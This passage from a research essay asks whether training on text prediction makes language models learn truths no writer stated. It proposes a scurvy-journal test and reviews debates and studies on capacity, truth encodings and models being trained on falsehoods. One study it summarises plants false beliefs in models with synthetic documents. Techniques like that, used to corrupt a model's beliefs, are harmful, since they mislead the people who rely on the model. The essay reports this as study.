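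Such a model reflects the ignorance of the people whose writing survives, mostly in libraries. TypewriterLM's books come largely from Harvard, and a farm labourer in 1913 would have been ignorant of different things than the people who wrote them. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, about 120 people talked to Talkie and a similar number talked to a modern model. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral, but the researchers similarly caution that such conversations can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

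As in Cunningham's Venus example, a vintage model could repeat its period's opinion of fish oil while its predictions of patients' notes reflected fish oil's actual effects. The leak tests and recall tests would not reveal this, because their questions are about events that somebody wrote down.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because the models are small. On easy multiple-choice questions from school science, where guessing would score about 25%, GPT-1900 scored 37%, TypewriterLM 43% and Talkie 56%. Qwen3-4B, which is about the size of GPT-1900 but was trained on far more text, scored 77%. If a model has trouble with school science, its failure to invent quantum theory is weak evidence about whether the theory was derivable from the physics of 1900. A success with a clean corpus would be much stronger evidence than a failure.

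### A test using old medical mistakes

This report began with a question about mistakes, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Liu tested whether a vintage model predicts people's mistakes better than the knowledge of their time would allow. Such a test needs many old texts whose errors varied with a truth that nobody knew at the time. The electron's charge would be a poor choice because physicists published only a handful of values.

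The history of scurvy might provide a suitable test case. In the nineteenth century, British ships carried citrus juice to prevent the disease, and in the 1860s the navy began to replace Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. People often called both juices "lime juice", and few thought the difference important. In 1918, animal experiments showed that juice from limes was much weaker against scurvy, and we now know that it contains less vitamin C.

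A ship's surgeon who ends his journal with a general conclusion about scurvy could be wrong in either of two ways, depending on which fruit his ship's juice came from. If it came from lemons and the crew stayed healthy, he may conclude that both lemon and lime juice reliably prevent scurvy. If it came from limes and the men fell ill, he may conclude that the juice is useless and that tainted tinned meat causes the disease, as some doctors thought around 1900.

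The test would use surgeons' handwritten journals, which are unlikely to be in a corpus of printed books. The researchers would use supply records to find out which fruit each ship had carried. They would give the model the part of each journal before the surgeon describes the crew's health, then have it assign probabilities to the two conclusions. If the model also read the surgeon's report that his men had scurvy, it would have his evidence, and knowing which fruit the ship carried would no longer help it predict his conclusion.

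Suppose that surgeons credited the juice on 90% of ships with lemons and 30% of ships with limes, and that half the ships carried lemons and half carried limes. A model with no information about the fruit should assign this conclusion a probability of 60% every time. A model that has learned part of the pattern might assign it 75% for ships with lemons and 45% for ships with limes.

| Probability that the surgeon credits the juice (lemons / limes) | Average loss | Loss after adding the fruit | Saving |
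|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0.971 bits | 0.675 bits | 0.296 bits |
| 75% / 45% | 0.761 bits | 0.675 bits | 0.086 bits |
| 90% / 30% | 0.675 bits | 0.675 bits | 0 |

The last two columns come from the second half of the test, in which the researchers supply the truth. They couldn't just tell the model how much vitamin C was in the juice, since it has never encountered the term. They could tell it in older words that the juice was worthless, but it might then copy this into the surgeon's conclusion. It would be safer to leave the model alone and correct its probabilities afterwards, using a formula such as

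adjusted log-odds = a + b × (model's log-odds) + c × (fruit)

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of one conclusion divided by that of the other, and the fruit is 1 for lemons and 0 for limes. The researchers would choose a, b and c using half the journals and measure the loss on the other half, with and without the last term. The difference is the saving from knowing the fruit.

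Both measurements are necessary. If adding information about the fruit does not lower the loss, the model may already have used that information, or the surgeons' conclusions may not have depended on the fruit. We can distinguish these cases by checking whether the model's own probabilities differ between the two kinds of ship. If they don't differ but adding the information lowers the loss, knowing the truth would have helped and the model did not use it.

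Limes became more common over the same decades in which doctors' opinions about scurvy were changing, so a model in this test could seem to distinguish the two fruits when it was only using the date. The researchers would need to compare ships from the same years, on voyages of similar length and with similar amounts of fresh food. They would also need to search the corpus for anyone who had already noticed that limes were weaker. They might not find enough journals. With the figures above, they would need about 70 to put a saving of 0.296 bits three standard errors above zero, and about 250 for a saving of 0.086 bits.

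To learn anything from a failure, the researchers would need to know that a model of that size could pass. They could use Liu's method to train two copies of a model, adding reports of the 1918 experiments to the corpus of only one. Comparing Ranke-4B models with cutoffs before and after 1918 would be easier but rougher. If even the models trained on reports of the experiments treated both kinds of ship alike, we could learn little from the earlier models' failure about what the older text contained.

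If a model with a cutoff before 1918 did distinguish the ships, it would have learned a regularity that no doctor in its corpus had recognised. The regularity might be that crews were healthier when their juice came from Sicily, which the model could learn without any idea of what a vitamin is.

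## Whether training gives a model the knowledge that would lower its loss

A model that could tell the lemon ships from the lime ships would predict the surgeons' conclusions better, but training wouldn't necessarily produce such a model. The model would have to learn the pattern during training and have enough capacity to represent it alongside everything else in the corpus.

### Three things that "forced" can mean

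The claim that predicting text forces a model to learn that limes are weaker than lemons against scurvy could mean three things. The first is that the knowledge is *needed*, so that no predictor without it can reach the lowest possible loss. The second is that the knowledge is *rewarded*, so that a model that already predicts as well as a person would still lower its loss by learning it. The third is that a real model, with limited size and training text, *learns* it.

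Perfect prediction can require knowledge that a model has no realistic prospect of learning, such as how to reverse a hash. Training works by small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, and a model that is a tenth of the way to reversing a good hash presumably predicts no better than one that hasn't started. Chess is different, because a model that gets slightly better at noticing undefended rooks also gets slightly better at predicting moves.

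One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. If a program wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show that the program can do anything impressive.

### Kulveit's objection and Yudkowsky's answer

In response to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit objects that human brains also face an open-ended prediction task. The objection draws on predictive coding, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes as the view that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, which is close to what a language model does with text. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, a job that requires a human brain to predict the combined results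 of a vast number of particle collisions.

In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in what they try to predict, how they are built and what limits they have. Both have to decide where to spend limited resources, and "predicting my errors would often be wasteful". He added that you learn little about a system from what its loss function would reward. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers and would gain a lot by succeeding, but they can't.

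Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being a human is not enough to solve the text task. He had not compared that task with everything one might call a brain's task. Kulveit answered that this doesn't show which task is harder, since his phone can easily store a random 50,000-digit number and a person can't, while people can do many things that the phone can't.

Yudkowsky then restated the argument he was attacking, that imitating human text can't take a system past human ability. Kulveit agreed that it fails but preferred a different reason, that text is a model's equivalent of sensory input and the whole universe helps to produce it. By the end, the two agreed that the task doesn't cap models at human level but still disagreed about Yudkowsky's argument for this.

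Later reviewers disagreed about the same step. One wrote that the essay's conclusion was correct but its reasoning was "locally invalid". Another objected that the essay makes the bold claim that the task is harder than being human, but then defends only the modest claim that being human isn't enough for it. A defender replied that the essay was about the direction in which the loss falls for a model of roughly human ability, and that its examples show better-than-human inference would lower it further.

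Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's reading that predicting text is harder than doing what humans do only as well as they do it. The commenter added that the same is true of practically every task, including calculating digits of pi. This makes the claim hard to dispute, but it concerns only what training rewards. There is always another digit of pi to calculate, but you can't tell from that how many digits a particular computer will reach.

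### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different issue in an 8 April 2023 comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that models are predictors and could become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict a person's words or *via* predicting them.

Christiano suggested comparing two ways of using a model to forecast the outcome of a news story. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. He thought each method was better in some ways. Models have picked up knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically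 important work.

The same question applies to the mate who glanced into the hold. To predict what he says, a model might work out from the crew's behaviour that the hold is probably flooded, then estimate how likely he is to have missed the water. Or it might reproduce the steps by which he looks into a dark hatch, assumes the best as usual, and says "dry". This requires information about what he saw and how he thinks, but not about whether the hold is flooded.

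Kulveit thought that the simplest way to predict systematic errors would often be to reproduce the process behind them. If models mostly predict mistaken people this way, they need the same false beliefs and faulty methods as those people, and any knowledge beyond the human level has to come from predicting something else. The two models that invented wrong answers to maths problems instead solved the problems correctly first, but their task gave them a reason to do so.

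Christiano's comparison would also work for case notes. Researchers could have a model predict a patient's ammonia level directly, then have it write out a doctor's reasoning before predicting the level. If the direct predictions were better, the model would probably have learned something about patients that doctors don't put into their reasoning. Christiano thought AI would transform the world well before models got close to perfect prediction, so researchers would need evidence to settle the question. Kulveit was also unsure whether GPT-4 had found its methods independently or picked them up from human text, and expected a mixture.

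### How large the incentive is

Knowing the state of the hold reduced the average loss on the mate's answer by 0.091 bits. Suppose a model could learn something that gave it this advantage in one passage per million tokens. The table compares this with two more ordinary things a model could learn, using assumed figures for both.

| What the model learns | How often it helps | Saving each time | Average saving per token |
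|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb should be singular or plural | Once in 50 tokens | 0.5 bits | 0.01 bits |
| A common fact, such as the capital of France | Once in 100,000 tokens | 5 bits | 0.00005 bits |
| The truth behind the mate's answer | Once in a million tokens | 0.091 bits | 0.000000091 bits |

On these figures, knowing the grammatical rule lowers the loss about 110,000 times as much as knowing the truth about the hold, and knowing the common fact lowers it about 550 times as much. The reduction from knowing the truth about the hold is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the model is certain of the truth. A model that could only guess at the state of the hold from other clues would lower its loss by less.

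The incentive is still not negligible over a whole corpus. Fifteen trillion tokens, the upper figure for Llama 3, would contain 15 million such passages, for a total saving of about 1.4 million bits. On average, about 110 passages would be enough to favour a predictor that had the truth over one that lacked it by a thousand to one, so the text would contain plenty of evidence. The harder part is for training to find the better predictor and for the model to have enough spare capacity.

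Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, studied how a model divides its limited capacity. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts in them, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. When the share rose above 30%, its recall began to improve steadily. Larger models had similar thresholds.

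They compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Each unit of capacity should go wherever it reduces the loss most. If a fact comes up with frequency f per token, storing one bit of information about it reduces the average loss by f bits per token. If the same capacity would save more than that on web text, the best use of it is to leave the fact out entirely. As a model grows, it runs out of easy improvements on web text, so rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues predict that the lowest frequency worth learning falls with the model's capacity M as

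f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They estimated from that loss that the exponent should be about 1.28, and it came out at 1.15 in an experiment with biographies of varying frequency. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

We can roughly apply this to the mate. Suppose that a yes-or-no truth takes one bit to store. If it saves a full bit whenever it comes up, its value is f, but if it saves only 0.091 bits, its value is 0.091f. It would have to come up about 11 times as often to deserve the same capacity, or the model would have to be about eight times as large. This is probably generous, because the model also has to learn which passages the truth bears on. (Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when models had to learn a simple calculation, the slope of a line between two points, so the problem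 isn't limited to isolated facts.)

### Truths that also help with correct text

The estimate changes if the same truth helps to predict other passages. Suppose that for every surgeon's wrong conclusion about lime juice, a corpus contains 20 entries in sick lists and supply records, and that knowing about the weakness of limes saves one bit on each entry. Learning about limes then saves 20.091 bits for every wrong conclusion, of which the conclusion itself accounts for less than half of one percent. A model that learned the truth would almost certainly have done so because of the other records. It could then use that knowledge to predict the mistaken surgeons after learning little more.

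If the truth affected only the wrong conclusions, learning it could lower the loss by only the 0.091 bits. The chess example follows the same pattern, since the tablebase's entire reduction in loss came from moves the amateur got right.

This supports Yudkowsky's broader conclusion but gives human error a smaller role in it. Knowledge that no surgeon had can help a model predict the sick lists, but knowing about limes would help nearly as much if the surgeons had never drawn any conclusions.

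Whether a model learns a fact also depends on how many other facts compete for its capacity. In one test on real Wikipedia biographies, Gu and colleagues removed half of the biographies but kept their total share of the text the same. The model learned four times as many facts, because each remaining one came up more often. Rewriting some of the biographies in a very compact form let it learn up to 20 times as many. A truth that appears in many kinds of passage has the same advantage as a fact that appears often.

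### Telling true text from false text

Knowing what is true can also help a model work out what sort of speaker it is predicting. A writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to go on to say that the earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can predict the second better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this advantage is enough to make a model distinguish truth from falsehood.

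They trained a small model on sequences containing two questions and two answers, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. In 99% of the sequences, both answers were right. In the rest, both were random. Noticing that the first answer was wrong therefore helped the model to predict the second. With many possible answers, the average saving is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

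where ρ is the share of true sequences. This is one bit when half are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are, which happens to be close to the saving for the mate.

The model memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of examples, but it still predicted a right answer to the second question even when the first answer was wrong. It learned to lower the probability of a right answer in such cases only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At about the same time, its internal numbers began to separate true sequences from false ones. So a small average reduction in loss was enough for the model to learn this, but the corpus consisted entirely of such sequences, whereas the mate's passage comes up once in a million tokens.

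A model trained on ordinary text shows some sign of the same habit. Llama 3 8B gave the right answer about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that falsehoods cluster in real text, citing labelled news articles in which two "certainly false" events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the labels seem to mark events that an article says did not happen, and an accurate article can contain many of those.

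In these experiments, "true" means the most common answer in the training data. If most of a corpus said Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same process would lead a model to treat writers who say "Canberra" as unreliable. A model could therefore learn to sort speakers very well without correcting a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when correct answers are no more common than wrong ones. He trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability the model assigned to the correct solution with the total it assigned to all the wrong solutions his program could have generated. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would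 assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 59%. When every error followed the same false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, and the small shortfall from 50% came mostly from the wrong solutions being shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on this corpus, though they put a lot of probability on solutions that never appeared in it, which lowers their scores.

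Krestnikov also trained larger models and tested them on new problems. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer the training text gave, so a model could learn to predict the error.

| How the training text chose its wrong answers | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
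| By a digit in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

In the case shown in the last row, the smaller model still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, by about 65% to 35%. The total falls below 50% because the model also puts probability on other wrong answers. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model has moved towards the false system or has just become less sure of the right answer.

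The preference for truth in the first row makes the model's predictions slightly worse. The right and wrong solutions were equally common, so the ideal split was 50–50, and a 59–41 split raises the average loss by about 0.024 bits. The preference comes from what is easy for a limited model to learn. Krestnikov withdrew his first explanation, that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress than a collection of errors, after his own follow-up tests didn't support it.

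He also withdrew the claim that the preference appears at every size. That claim rested on comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, and the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer the higher probability in 87% of comparisons. But if the correct answer gets half of the probability and ten errors split the other half, the correct answer is more likely than any single error, even though the model would still produce an error half the time. This is the same majority-vote effect, which, as Abreu and colleagues note, requires uncorrelated errors.

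A consistent falsehood therefore mostly removes the model's preference for correct solutions. When Krestnikov made solutions that followed the false rule outnumber correct ones 60 to 40, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. With that rule, the model still favoured the correct solution in about 56% of pairs, and he doesn't know why.

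### Teaching falsehoods to a model that has the truth

A model that has already learned a fact rarely switches to a falsehood until much of its new training text is false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained existing models further on text about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the new text was false, 27–33% when half was false, and over 55% when 90% or more was false.

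At an even split, the models favoured the falsehood less than half the time. This isn't evidence that training favours true statements over false ones, because the models had already learned the facts from earlier text, and a quarter to a third of their answers matched neither option. The models also tended to switch answers suddenly after long stable periods.

Written corrections don't necessarily help either. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as fact, with a warning at the top of each that it was false. The models still absorbed the plausible claims. The warnings weakened the models' belief in only the most outrageous ones, even when they listed exactly which parts were untrue. This is a problem for the sceptic's third premise, that written material is enough to predict a mistaken character as well as anyone could, because a model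 can be trained on a claim and its correction on the same page without learning to treat the claim as false.

In all these experiments, the researchers either wrote the truth into the training text or started with models that had already learned it. The results are therefore evidence about whether a model picks the right answer from a mixture, not about whether it can find one that nobody wrote.

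### Why current systems don't settle the question

The abilities of the best current systems are weak evidence on this last question, because developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning, often on problems where a program can check the answer. A model trained this way can find methods that are in nobody's text, because the training rewards any method that works. If such a model solves a problem that no person has solved, we can't tell how much of the ability came from predicting text. The same uncertainty applies, on a smaller scale, to GPT-1900's physics score.

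Later training can hide knowledge as well as add it, since developers may train a model to decline certain questions or answer cautiously. A better test would use a model trained only to predict text and measure the probabilities it gives to the records, rather than its answers to questions.
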